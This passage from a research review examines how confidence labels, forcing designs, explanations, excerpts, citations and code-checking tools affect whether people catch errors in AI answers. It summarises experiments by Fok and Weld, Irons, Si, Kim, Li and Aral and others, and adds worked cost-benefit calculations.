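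Another problem is that the same confidence percentage could persuade one person to check an answer and another not to, because people interpret it differently. In eight interviews for *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren and colleagues found that some people read "85% confident" as the chance that the answer was right, while others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate. One participant took high confidence to mean that the AI had already verified its answer, so they wouldn't need to check it. Another said that a confidence mark would show "how much research I should put in myself".

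People also respond to such numbers when the numbers carry no information. In the fact-checking experiment, high-certainty verdicts were wrong as often as low-certainty ones because the researchers had chosen the claims that way. Participants still used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones. The experiment had only eight claims, so differences between them may explain some of that gap, but the result suggests that showing an overconfident model's confidence could discourage users from making checks they need.

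### Making people act first

People can ignore a mark or a button. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, many people ignored a search button under the chatbot, and the researchers concluded that having a tool available is not enough to prevent overreliance. A stricter approach is *cognitive forcing*, in which the interface is designed so that people have to think before they can accept an AI's suggestion. They may have to give their own answer first, wait, or ask to see the suggestion.

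*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared these three designs. Its 199 participants tried to reduce the carbohydrates in meals by swapping ingredients, and most had advice from a simulated AI. People with a forcing design accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who immediately saw the advice with an explanation or a confidence rating. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. On average, the benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking (known as "need for cognition"). A company that relies on satisfaction scores could easily drop the design that prevents the most mistakes, and keeping it may do little for the people who most need help.

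These designs prompt thinking rather than checking. Most people have some idea whether rice or chicken contains more carbohydrate, so making them answer first gives them something to compare with the AI's advice. Someone who wants to know a clinic's Saturday hours usually has no such knowledge, so their guess that it closes at noon would be poor evidence against an AI answer of one o'clock. For a claim like this, the required step would have to involve the evidence, such as opening the clinic's hours page before the user can save the appointment.

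Asking a question is a milder way to make people think. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Valdemar Danry and colleagues, 2023), 204 people judged whether statements on divisive subjects were logically sound. They were better at spotting flawed reasoning when an AI turned its explanation into a question than when it simply gave the explanation. The AI was always right, so the result doesn't show that its questions would help people notice its errors.

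In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 participants answered logic questions from a US law school admission test and estimated quantities from images, first alone and then again after seeing a language model's advice. For some people, the advice included a warning about relying on it. For others, it highlighted the uncertain parts or gave the reasoning without the final answer, so that they had to work out the conclusion themselves. These changes reduced overreliance but generally did not make people better at telling when to rely on the model. Warren and colleagues note that the highlighting also made people more likely to reject correct answers. Because everyone answered alone first, the experiment can't show the effect of that step.

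People can therefore reject more wrong answers and still make more mistakes overall. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong, and people normally accept 6 of the wrong ones and reject 5 of the right ones. If an intervention leads them to accept only 4 wrong answers but reject 12 right ones, their mistakes rise from 11 to 16. The change would still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer did much more harm than rejecting a right one, as it might with a drug dose.

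Another problem with requiring a step is that people may do only what is required. He and Liu's participants had to cite at least four sources in their essays. They cited about five and a half on average with every layout, but those with hover cards opened only 1.2 sources to read. In the first car-buying experiment, people had to run at least one search before choosing. On the question with the error, 30 of the 51 who used the AI tool ran exactly one.

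A compulsory step also takes time on every answer, including the right ones. At the £15 an hour used for the clinic, a 30-second delay costs 12.5p per answer, or £12.50 over 100 answers. If only one of those answers is wrong and the step always catches it, the error would have to cost more than £12.50 for the delay to be worthwhile. That could be true for drug doses but not for film running times. A system could require the extra step only when the stakes are high, but it would have to identify those cases correctly.

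### General warnings and specific steps

Most major chatbots display a standing notice that the AI can make mistakes and users should double-check its answers. It is easy to add and may have some effect. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Luise Metzger and colleagues in which statements about a chatbot's limitations reduced excessive trust. But the notice is the same on right and wrong answers, so it can't help users decide which ones to check. Users may also already know that AI makes mistakes. In the medical experiment, many participants in the plain group checked responses because AI had given them wrong answers before.

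A general warning can raise the user's estimate of the chance of error, but it doesn't change the cost of checking. In the clinic example, raising that estimate from 2% to 4% doubles the value of a check to £2.16, still less than the £2.50 cost of a ten-minute search. With a link to the Saturday row of the hours page, checking is worthwhile even at 2%.

This argument is plausible, but none of the experiments described here gave some people a general warning and others a specific step for the same answer. The red marks in the car-buying experiment come close to a specific step. The marks came with no instruction to check, but they highlighted one measurement, and people could ask about it in the search box already on the screen.

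The largest test of wording measured only impressions. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a plant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Half of the answers were wrong. Some screenshots had a confidence label or percentage, and others had source icons or a sentence about how much the sources agreed. One version of the plant answer included a warning that few sources gave the same instructions and advice to double-check with "your favourite gardening resource". This advice is more specific than "AI can make mistakes", but the user still has to find a page and know what to look for on it.

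Across all the confidence displays, participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 on average and low-confidence answers at 3.62. They saw a still image and had no decision to make, so these ratings can't show whether the sentence would have led anyone to check a gardening guide.

A suggested step can be specific and still be a poor choice, as in the drug question. The correct answer gave the starting dose of labetalol, a blood pressure medicine, as 100 mg twice a day, and the wrong answer gave 500 mg. Both ended by advising the user to consult a healthcare professional, which is sensible before taking the drug but may mean waiting days for an appointment. The official prescribing information lists the starting dose, so a link to that line with the words "compare the starting dose" would let the user spot the fivefold error in under a minute.

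## Does an easier check help people catch errors?

Someone who opens the official dosing line for labetalol to check an AI's answer still has to notice that the doses differ. An easier check may help by leaving less to read, but it may also hurt if it leaves out the text that would have exposed the error.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI's explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. For the two together to do better than either would alone, which is called *complementary performance*, the person has to be able to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, so as to accept the right ones and overrule the rest. Many explanations only describe how the AI reached its answer, for example by highlighting the words that influenced it most. This rarely helps, because an AI can reach a wrong answer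 for a plausible reason and a right answer for a bad one. Verifying also has to take less work than solving the problem, or the person might as well ignore the AI. Mazes meet this condition, since following a marked route is much quicker than finding one.

Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from published studies as evidence. They judged that the explanations in 24 of them did not let people verify the answer. Only three of those 24 showed complementary performance, and in all three, people also achieved it with just the AI's answer and a confidence score. The other five tasks had explanations that allowed verification, and all five showed complementary performance. The split is sharp, but Fok and Weld labelled the tasks after the results were published, and someone who didn't know the results might have labelled some of them differently. One of the five is the maze experiment, where a highlighted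 route made no clear difference on small and medium mazes, so being able to verify an answer easily is not always enough.

An explanation with an obvious fault might also help people who can't verify the answer. For example, a doctor should be suspicious of a lung cancer detector if the explanation for its diagnosis highlights something outside the lung. Fok and Weld accept this but think such faults are rare.

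*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for this reply. In the study, 308 people answered difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, with help from an AI that was right half the time. When the AI was wrong, people agreed with it 83.3% of the time if its explanation was consistent and 69.7% of the time if its explanation contradicted itself. In one contradictory explanation, the AI said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half.

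This only partly answers Fok and Weld. A reader can test the answer by dividing 213 by 430, which gives about half, even though both figures come from the AI. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and those three questions may have been easier. Across all 12 wrong answers, explanations raised the rate at which people agreed from about 73% to about 80%.

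Recognising an error also doesn't always lead to the right answer. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that labels images correctly only 10% of the time but whose explanations always let users tell whether it is right. Users who reject an answer have to rely on their own ability, so someone who gets 80% right alone would reach 82% with the AI's help, and someone who gets 50% right would reach 55%. Checking a clinic's hours page is more useful because it gives the user the correct hours as well as revealing the mistake.

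### The whole article, three paragraphs or an AI explanation

Irons and colleagues made the most direct comparison of shorter and longer evidence. Their 162 participants each judged 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened species. The answers covered where a study took place, what technology it used, what threatened the animal, what the study found and what actions it recommended. A button beside each answer opened the whole article for one group of 54, the three best-matching paragraphs for another 54, and an AI-written explanation for the rest.

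The AI's real answers were all accurate, so the researchers had it write plausible wrong ones and used these for 30% of the answers. For a study in Scotland, for example, the wrong location was Alberta, Canada.

| Evidence | Time per correct judgment | Overall accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted, per 100 answers | Right answers rejected, per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
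| Whole article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | 8 | 6 |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | 6 | 11 |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | 18 | 1 |

The last two columns follow from the published averages. Accuracy includes the right answers that people accepted and the wrong ones they rejected, while acceptance includes every answer they accepted, right or wrong. Subtracting acceptance from accuracy therefore leaves the number of wrong answers rejected minus the number accepted. For the AI explanation, accuracy was 80.8% and acceptance was 86.5%, so in every 100 answers, people accepted about six more wrong ones than they rejected. As 30 of every 100 answers were wrong, they accepted about 18 of those and rejected about 12.

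The differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be chance, but people who read the AI explanation missed three times as many errors as people who read the three paragraphs. Nearly all of their mistakes were accepting wrong answers, while about two-thirds of the other group's mistakes were rejecting right ones. Overall accuracy combines both kinds of mistake, so someone who looked only at that column might choose the AI explanation because it is fastest.

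Overall accuracy would be even more misleading if errors were rarer. Suppose only 5 answers in 100 were wrong and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. Accuracy would then be about 95% with the AI explanation, 90% with the article and 84% with the paragraphs. But people given the explanation would accept three of the five wrong answers, compared with about one for each of the other groups. Compared with the explanation, the paragraphs would prevent two missed errors per 100 answers but lead people to reject about 13 more right answers. The paragraphs would be the better choice only if missing an error did more than about six and a half times as much harm as rejecting a right answer.

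People who saw the AI explanation didn't seem to notice that they were missing more errors. Average confidence was between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5 in all three groups. The explanation group also rated the AI's answers as more trustworthy, at 5.4 out of 7 compared with 4.1 for the article group and 4.3 for the paragraph group, although the share of wrong answers was the same.

The way the researchers produced the explanations probably accounts for some of this. They told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they actually asked the model that wrote the answers to justify them. It still sometimes pointed out that an answer was wrong, but an AI told to look for mistakes might do so more often.

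Accuracy also depended on the type of answer. For short answers, such as a location, it was about the same with all three kinds of evidence. For lists and summaries, such as the main finding, people were less accurate overall, and those with the AI explanation did clearly worse than those with the whole article. People with the three paragraphs also did somewhat worse than those with the article, though that gap could be chance (p = 0.08). The three-paragraph group accepted fewer of these longer answers than the article group, perhaps because they rejected whatever they couldn't fully confirm. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory.

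These results include only people who appeared to use the evidence. To be included, people with the paragraphs or the explanation had to open the evidence for at least four of the five answers about an article, while people with the whole article had to open it only once. Some people with the whole article may have guessed a few answers, so the results may understate how well careful readers of the article did.

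### When the explanation is wrong

In an earlier experiment, an AI generated explanations without being asked to take a side. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, gave 80 people 20 claims each to judge. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify, and checking each one required at least two sentences from Wikipedia. Some participants saw ten Wikipedia passages. Others saw an explanation of whether the claim was true, generated from the same passages by ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5.

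Overall accuracy was 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation, compared with 59% for people who saw only the claim. The explanation was much faster, at 1.01 minutes per claim compared with 2.53. The results look very different once the claims are split by whether ChatGPT was right, which it was 78% of the time:

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
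|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's case for and against | 73% | 56% |

On the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than chance. These claims were also harder, since even people with the passages got only 54% of them right. People shown both the passages and the explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they seem to have read both. They still did worse on these claims than people who saw only the passages, though the size of that gap is uncertain because each group had only 16 people.

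Making ChatGPT argue both sides largely stopped people from relying on it too much, but they got fewer claims right when its single explanation would have been correct. By these figures, showing both sides improves overall accuracy only if the single explanation is wrong more than 40% of the time. With a model that is wrong less often than that, it would lower overall accuracy, though it might still be worth using where a missed error would do serious harm.

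Current models are far more accurate than GPT-3.5, so they should produce fewer wrong explanations, but the remaining ones may be no easier to spot. When participants who saw only the explanation correctly overruled it, they did so about 41% of the time because it contradicted itself. If newer models contradict themselves less often, readers will have that clue less often.

### What happened when people could open a source

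In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people could choose whether to check the answers. Some answers came with three links to real, relevant pages, which the researchers judged mostly accurate. Some came with an explanation, some with both and some with neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web themselves.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
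|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

People rejected few wrong answers in any version, partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Sources helped with both right and wrong answers, while explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. As in the study by Si and colleagues, adding an explanation to the evidence led people to catch fewer errors.

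Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. People opened one for 25% of the wrong answers that had links. They rejected 37.0% of the wrong answers whose sources they opened, compared with 24.2% when they opened nothing. This is one of the few experiments that measured both factors in the formula for errors caught. Multiplying these two rates gives about 9%, so people opened a source and then rejected the answer for about one in eleven wrong answers with links. They would have rejected some of those anyway. People who open sources may also be more careful in general, so opening a source may not explain the whole difference.

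Surprisingly, people still accepted 63% of wrong answers after opening a relevant source. One reason may be that the links led to whole pages. To check the claim about Brazil, someone had to find its population and the total for South America, then compare them. People spent about a minute longer on answers for which they opened a source. Deep links to the two figures would remove most of the searching, but the experiment didn't include any.

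People did better when a researcher was watching. In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people thought aloud on a video call while using ChatGPT. Those who checked sources rejected seven wrong answers and accepted four. In one case, ChatGPT used the wrong size for a Go board when calculating how many grains of rice would be on the last square. The participant accepted the result at first, then caught the mistake by checking a source.

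### Lower trust without more editing

A system can do more of the checking by matching every claim in an answer to a passage. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that does this and tested it on 26 NASA researchers. Each researcher revised two AI-written drafts about Mars exploration, asking a chatbot questions about four papers. For one draft, the interface divided the chatbot's answers into claims, showed which ones the papers supported, and listed relevant claims the answers had left out. For the other draft, the researchers could click a highlighted sentence to see the source text.

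The detailed version lowered trust in the AI from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7, but people edited the drafts about as much as they did with the simpler version. On a scale where 1 means that someone changed nothing, the average was 0.75 with the detailed version and 0.73 with the simpler one. People also found the detailed version harder to use.

Time pressure was probably part of the reason. The researchers advised people to spend about 20 minutes on each draft, and the chatbot took around 90 seconds to answer a new question. One participant said they relied on the AI more and checked less because time was short. The warnings were also in the wrong place. They appeared on the chatbot's answers, so a user who saw an unsupported claim had to work out whether the draft contained the same mistake.

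How much people edit is a poor measure of how many errors they catch, because someone who confirms a sentence and leaves it alone gets the same score as someone who never reads it. The study shows that people can become more suspicious without editing much more, but not whether they removed more errors.

### Checks that run something

A programmer who checks AI-written code by running it has to choose an input, add commands to display the values they want to see, and match the output to the code. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested an editor that does much of this automatically. It shows the values the program produces at each line and updates them whenever the code changes.

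Eight participants used this display, and nine had an ordinary button to run the code. Each person did two tasks, with five AI suggestions for each. One task was to find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a text, returning the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie. None of the suggestions for this task was correct. The other task was to calculate statistics from a table about dogs, and two of its suggestions were correct.

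Of the nine people without the display, three submitted faulty code for the letter task and thought it was right, and three ran out of time on the dog task before they had worked out which suggestions were right. None of the eight people with the display had either problem. On each task, the difference between the groups could easily be chance (p = 0.206). One person failed both tasks, so five of the nine people without the display failed at least once. A standard test comparing that with zero of eight gives p = 0.03, but Ferdowsi and colleagues didn't report this comparison, and choosing a test after seeing the results makes it weaker evidence.

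Participants' behavior on the letter task supports the idea that the display helped. Five of the eight people who had it found the problem by noticing two pairs with the same count. Only one person without it found the problem by looking at such intermediate values. Of the three who missed the problem, one never ran the code, and another relied on an incorrect comment in the AI's code that ties were resolved alphabetically.

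The display also seems to have made checking easier. On the dog task, people who had it spent 14% of their time in the panel of suggestions, compared with 30% for the others, and found the task less demanding. They weren't clearly faster on either task. Like any test, a live display covers only the input it is given, so users won't see that the code handles ties wrongly if their sample text has no tie.

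A system can help by choosing which input the user checks. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) presents TiCoder, a tool that asks the user about specific examples. Suppose someone wants a function that recognises lowercase words joined with an underscore. TiCoder might ask whether "aa_bb_cc" should count. If the user says no, it discards every version of the code that accepts this text.

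To choose a question, TiCoder has an AI write several versions of the code and several possible tests, then runs every test on every version. Each test splits the versions into those that pass and those that fail, and TiCoder scores the test by dividing the size of the smaller group by the size of the larger one. With ten versions, a test that splits them five and five scores 1, and a test that splits them nine and one scores 0.11. An even split is best because either answer eliminates half of the versions. If every test splits the remaining versions evenly, three questions reduce eight versions to one.

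*Intent Formalization* (2026) reports an experiment in which 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often with TiCoder as without it. They also reported a lower mental load. The improvement in correct judgments is the largest in any of these studies, but it comes from a small group working on short benchmark problems. Fakhoury and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the user always answered the tool's questions correctly. Within five questions, the share of problems where the tool's first choice of code was right rose by an average of about 46 percentage points. Real users will sometimes answer wrongly, so that figure is closer to an upper limit.

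TiCoder can miss an error that all versions of the code share. A test that every version passes scores zero, which gives the tool no basis for showing it to the user. The user also has to know the right answer to each question. Programmers often do, because they know what they want the code to do without relying on the AI. But someone looking up a clinic's hours can't tell from their own intentions whether it should close at one on Saturday. The method should therefore work better for requests such as sorting a spreadsheet than for questions of fact.

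### When a short excerpt is enough

Fok and Weld use two examples to show that a highlighted excerpt can confirm some AI answers but mislead people about others. If an AI says Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, a highlighted sentence from a trusted biography is enough to confirm it. But if an AI says a film review is positive, it can highlight the review's praise for the special effects even though the review ends by calling the film terrible.

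How well an excerpt works as a check depends on whether text elsewhere in the source could change the conclusion. One passage from a reliable biography is probably enough to confirm Einstein's birthplace, but whether a review is positive, a list is complete or a finding is the main one depends on the rest of the document. This fits the results of Irons and colleagues, who found that the choice of evidence made little difference for short answers but more for lists and summaries. They cite a study by Bradley Butcher and colleagues in which people worked faster with retrieved passages than with the full text but were more likely to miss key information.

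An excerpt that contains only part of the evidence can be especially misleading because it still looks relevant. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the ten passages contained all the necessary sentences for 81.5% of claims and at least one of them for 93%, so people had some but not all of the evidence for about one claim in nine. Both people and ChatGPT were less accurate when evidence was missing. ChatGPT's explanations were right for 80.4% of claims with complete evidence and 67.6% of the others. People can also overlook some of the evidence they do have. One participant, judging the false claim that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times, noticed only a couple of tours in the passages but still accepted the claim. ChatGPT's explanation had listed nine tours, with the correct conclusion that the evidence didn't support the claim.

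The clinic's page could cause the same problem. Suppose the Saturday row says "9 to 1", but a note at the top says that the clinic closes on the last Saturday of each month. If the AI copies only the row into its answer, the excerpt will support the wrong hours about one Saturday in four, however carefully the user reads it. A deep link to the row would open the page that contains the note, though the user may not scroll up to see it.

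A system could look for such notes and show them too. PaperTrail's list of omitted claims is meant to do this for research papers, and one participant in that study thought that "errors often occur in LLMs through stripping context". But the list can include only claims the system finds. In tests on two existing collections of scientific claims, PaperTrail's method recovered 62% of one and 88% of the other.

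For lists and summaries, it may be better to let people read the whole source if it is short. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people took only about 13 seconds longer per answer with the full article than with the three paragraphs. Those were short news articles, though, and few people would read a 60-page report to check one sentence.

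## Can a visible source raise trust without any checking?

People often don't open the links in an AI answer. Even unopened, a link may make the answer look well researched. If the link persuades people that the answer is probably right, they have less reason to open it.

By the decision rule from the clinic example, a check is worth less to a user who thinks an error is less likely. If a user gets the bare answer and puts the chance of error at 5%, the ten-minute search is just worthwhile, because it is worth £2.70 and costs £2.50. Now suppose the assistant adds a link to the health service's home page, which halves the search to five minutes, or £1.25. If the link also lowers the user's estimate to 2%, the check is worth only £1.08, so the user skips it even though it is now cheaper.

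A link makes checking more worthwhile only if it reduces the effort of checking by a larger factor than it reduces the user's estimate of the chance of error. A deep link to the Saturday row makes the check so quick that the link would have to lower that estimate from 5% to below about 0.15% to cancel the benefit, which is a large drop for one link to cause. Vague links are a bigger concern because they may reassure users just as much while saving them less work.

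*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates users who can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer, or verify it with extra effort. They choose based on their beliefs about the AI and update those beliefs after seeing the outcome. Overreliance spreads when users switch from verifying answers to accepting them. Experiments are needed to test whether a visible source shifts real people's beliefs enough to matter.

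### The same answer with and without references

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested how presentation affects trust in AI answers, using a sample of 4,927 US adults in March and April 2024. Each person read answers from Google's AI search to nine queries, such as whether more gun control leads to more or less crime. The researchers kept the text the same and randomly varied its presentation. For example, 814 people saw plain AI answers, 785 saw clickable references and 817 saw coloured highlighting. People rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness on seven-point scales, which the researchers averaged into a trust score. They also rated how willing they would be to share the answer with a friend, but they did not have to decide whether any claim was true.

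References raised trust by 0.091 points and willingness to share by 0.121, small effects of about 0.08 and 0.07 standard deviations. The evidence for them is weaker than it first appears because the main analysis treats each person's nine ratings as independent, which overstates the precision. When Li and Aral reassigned people to groups at random 500 times, gaps this large appeared by chance about 3% of the time for trust and 4% for sharing.

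The researchers then tested whether the quality of the references mattered. In seven of the nine answers, they could replace one reference with a broken or irrelevant link, and each person in the references group saw three altered answers. The bad links changed trust by −0.021 and willingness to share by −0.008, both small enough to be chance. But only one reference per answer changed, and people would usually have had to click it to notice, so the result suggests that few people looked closely. It is weak evidence of how someone reacts after landing on a dead page.

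A bad reference is also different from a wrong answer, and the text of the answers never changed. But one answer happened to contain a serious error. When asked about government policy to fight inflation, Google's AI included higher spending and lower taxes, which are ways to fight *deflation*. It cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". References clearly raised trust on only three topics, and this was one of them, even though the cited article would have exposed the mistake. The vaccine answer also contained an error, about who should get a booster, but references made no clear difference to trust on that topic.

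Even so, the extra trust doesn't seem to have cancelled the benefit of having something to check. People shown references spent 5.9 seconds longer on each page and made 0.33 more clicks. Some increase was almost inevitable, since the plain answers had no links, and the counts include clicks on the rating questions. But across the AI answers, each extra point of trust was associated with only 1.1 seconds less on the page. If trust caused that difference, a rise of 0.091 points would shorten the visit by about a tenth of a second, far less than the 5.9 seconds added by references.

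That extra attention may have had little effect. It shrank as people worked through the nine answers, and people whose first answer contained a bad reference trusted that answer about as much as others did. But this last comparison is too imprecise to rule out a drop in trust twice as large as the average gain from references.

Uncertainty colouring had a larger effect in the opposite direction, lowering trust by 0.157 points and willingness to share by 0.179. Green meant that Google had found similar content elsewhere, and orange meant that it had found conflicting content or none. Answers with only orange scored a further 0.338 lower on trust and 0.490 lower on sharing than answers with both colours. No answer had only green, so we can't tell whether all-green answers would have raised trust. People with coloured answers also spent about five seconds less on each page, so their lower trust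 did not lead them to examine the answers more closely. The researchers had removed the references from these answers, so people had no sources to open.

### Random citations and extra citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a small number that displayed a web address when the cursor rested on it. Some people saw addresses from a web search for the answer, while others saw addresses drawn at random from other participants' questions. On a scale from 1 to 10, average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so one citation raised average trust about as much as five.

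In the researchers' statistical model, a citation raised trust by 0.394 points, but the gain was 0.268 points smaller if the citation was random. Much of that reduction is probably a chance difference between the people in the two groups, because people rarely checked the citations. A random citation looked the same as a valid one until someone hovered over it, and people did that for only 9.8% of answers with citations. For those hovers alone to lower the average by 0.268 points, each would have to lower trust by about 2.7 points, yet answers with random citations that people had hovered over still averaged 7.55. The remaining gain from random citations, about 0.13 points, could also be chance, especially since this analysis too treats each person's ratings as independent.

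Ding and colleagues count these hovers as checks, though they revealed only a web address. People gave lower trust ratings to answers they had checked this way. The abstract describes this as a decrease in trust when people checked, but doubtful people may just check more, as the researchers predicted. When people checked random citations, they trusted the answers about as much as answers with no citations, so seeing an irrelevant address may have removed the benefit of having a citation. People still trusted the chatbot's later answers about as much as before.

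People also seem to prefer answers with more citations. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people comparing two anonymous AI answers to their own questions. In the researchers' model, an answer one standard unit ahead on citations would win about 55% of the time if nothing else differed. In a sample of about 800 conversations, they used a language model to sort citations by whether the cited page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Supporting and irrelevant citations had nearly the same association with winning (coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27), while contradicting ones had no clear association.

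Most voters probably never opened the citations, so their votes don't show that people can't tell good citations from bad ones. Some "irrelevant" pages were on a related topic and may still have been useful. Longer answers also won more often, and they have room for more citations of every kind. Miroyan and colleagues call their analysis purely correlational, and voting for an answer is not the same as believing it.

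### Why a larger experiment found so little

The screenshot experiment by Warren and colleagues seems to contradict these results. Its 5,151 participants included a comparison group who saw neither source icons nor a confidence label. The type of label explained less than half a percent of the variation in people's ratings. Trust was 0.16 standard deviations higher with source icons than with confidence percentages, but not clearly higher than with no label. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the labels made no clear difference to trust, while correctness made a difference of 1.9 standard deviations.

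The experiment was large but could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Li and Aral found, so the two results are compatible. The published statistics imply that about 4,100 participants saw some indication of confidence, leaving roughly 520 with source icons alone and 520 with no label. If icons raised trust by 0.08 standard deviations, a comparison between groups of that size would detect it only about a quarter of the time. The correction for comparing many labels would lower those odds further. Li and Aral had somewhat larger groups and nine ratings from each person, so they could detect smaller differences.

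The designs also differed in ways that could matter. Nobody in the screenshot experiment could open a source, and an icon in a picture may be less reassuring than a working link. Some of Li and Aral's participants may have trusted an answer more because they opened a page and found that it supported the answer. This probably explains little of their result, because bad links did not clearly lower trust. The choice of topics may also matter. Li and Aral found a clear effect on only three of nine topics, and Warren and colleagues used just three, none about public policy. Their participants also saw a single answer and had nothing to decide, so they had little reason to think about its source.

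### Footnotes as proof

Interviews help explain why an unopened source might reassure someone. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026), 20 people recruited at a London university used Microsoft's Copilot assistant in a web browser to look up the health effects of a cooking ingredient and plan a day out, describing their thoughts aloud as they worked. Many knew that AI can make things up, but for factual questions they generally took a citation as a sign that it hadn't. One said that if the answer contained what they needed, "I would not go the extra step" of looking at the cited site.

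Another participant asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme. Copilot cited a page from an NHS trust, and the participant took its web address as a sign of reliability. The interviewer asked what the site was about. It was for SAGE & THYME, a training course on talking to people in distress. The participant still thought the answer was correct because it sounded logical, but began to wonder whether it was true. They might never have noticed the mismatch without the interviewer's question, even though they had the page open.

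Seymour and colleagues suggest that people take citations as a quick sign of truth because citations in academic writing usually support the text. Students may be especially likely to think this way, and the participants' average age was 25. But one of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed outside a university setting also felt that a link made it seem that the AI "actually went in and did research". The same person had previously followed AI links to fake or missing websites, so a bad experience does not necessarily stop someone from trusting links.

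In real conversations, Biswas and Lin found that users were generally more likely to question or dispute an answer that appealed to research, experts or another authority. This is some evidence against the idea that such appeals make people passive, but it doesn't show that they make people more sceptical. Assistants may appeal to authority more often on contentious subjects, and users who felt reassured may have left without replying.

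### When is the extra trust deserved?

Trusting an answer more because it has a source is sensible if answers with sources are more often right. For example, in the audit of election answers by de la Fuente and colleagues, answers without citations tended to be worse. If users' trust rises in line with accuracy, they may check less without being worse off.

A visible source can raise trust too far. Suppose 10% of an assistant's answers are wrong, and it attaches a link to 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. A user who sees a link should lower the estimated chance of error from 10% to about 7%. In the clinic example, a check would then be worth £3.72, enough to justify even the ten-minute search. A user who lowers the estimate to 2% would mistakenly skip that search. If the assistant attaches links to nearly all its answers, right or wrong, a link should hardly change the estimate.

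A source can also move trust in the right direction if people see what it contains. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested citations that show how a chatbot calculated a figure. In its example, a chatbot reports that 31.3% of a shop's mobile visitors from South Africa abandon their purchase between the cart and the checkout. Hovering over the figure reveals that 67.3% of these visitors put something in their cart and 36% reached the checkout, so the 31.3% is a share of all these visitors. A shop manager might easily have taken it for the share of those with something in their cart who left, which is about 47%.

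In one experiment, 90 people rated correct claims as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation. In another, 90 different people rated wrong claims as less accurate with the citations than with either computer code or no explanation. The citations shifted trust in the right direction both times, though the two experiments tested different uses of the tool and measured ratings rather than decisions. Hovering also displayed the evidence itself, whereas in the experiment by Ding and colleagues it displayed only an address.

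Even undeserved trust may do little damage if enough people open the source. If people accept an answer whenever their trust passes some threshold, a rise of 0.08 standard deviations in trust would push at most about 3 people in 100 over it. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points more often when they opened a source than when they didn't. If opening the source caused that whole difference, it would offset the extra trust as long as people opened sources on about a quarter of wrong answers. Kim's participants opened about that many, and links did help them reject more wrong answers overall. But Pew Research Center found a click rate of only 1% for Google's AI summaries. At that rate, for every 800 wrong answers, opening sources would prevent people from accepting about one, while the extra trust could lead them to accept as many as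 24 more.

This is a rough calculation from two very different experiments, and trust ratings may not predict what people accept. Irons and colleagues suggest that their participants may have trusted the AI more because they had already accepted more of its answers.

To settle the question, researchers would need to separate how reliable an answer looks from how easy it is to check. They could randomly assign people to see the same right and wrong answers with no source, the name of a source they can't open, a link to a home page, or a deep link. People would estimate the chance that each answer is wrong before acting on it. The researchers would then record which sources people open and which answers they accept, keeping those who never click in the analysis. Comparing the unopenable name with no source would isolate the effect of a visible source on trust, and comparing the name with the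 links would show what the chance to check adds.

Such an experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 73% in the share of wrong answers people accept, researchers would need about 3,500 judgments of wrong answers for each version, and more if each person judged several. Search companies have enough users to run it under everyday conditions, but Li and Aral think the companies are unlikely to publish the results.

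## What happens when the source does not support the answer?

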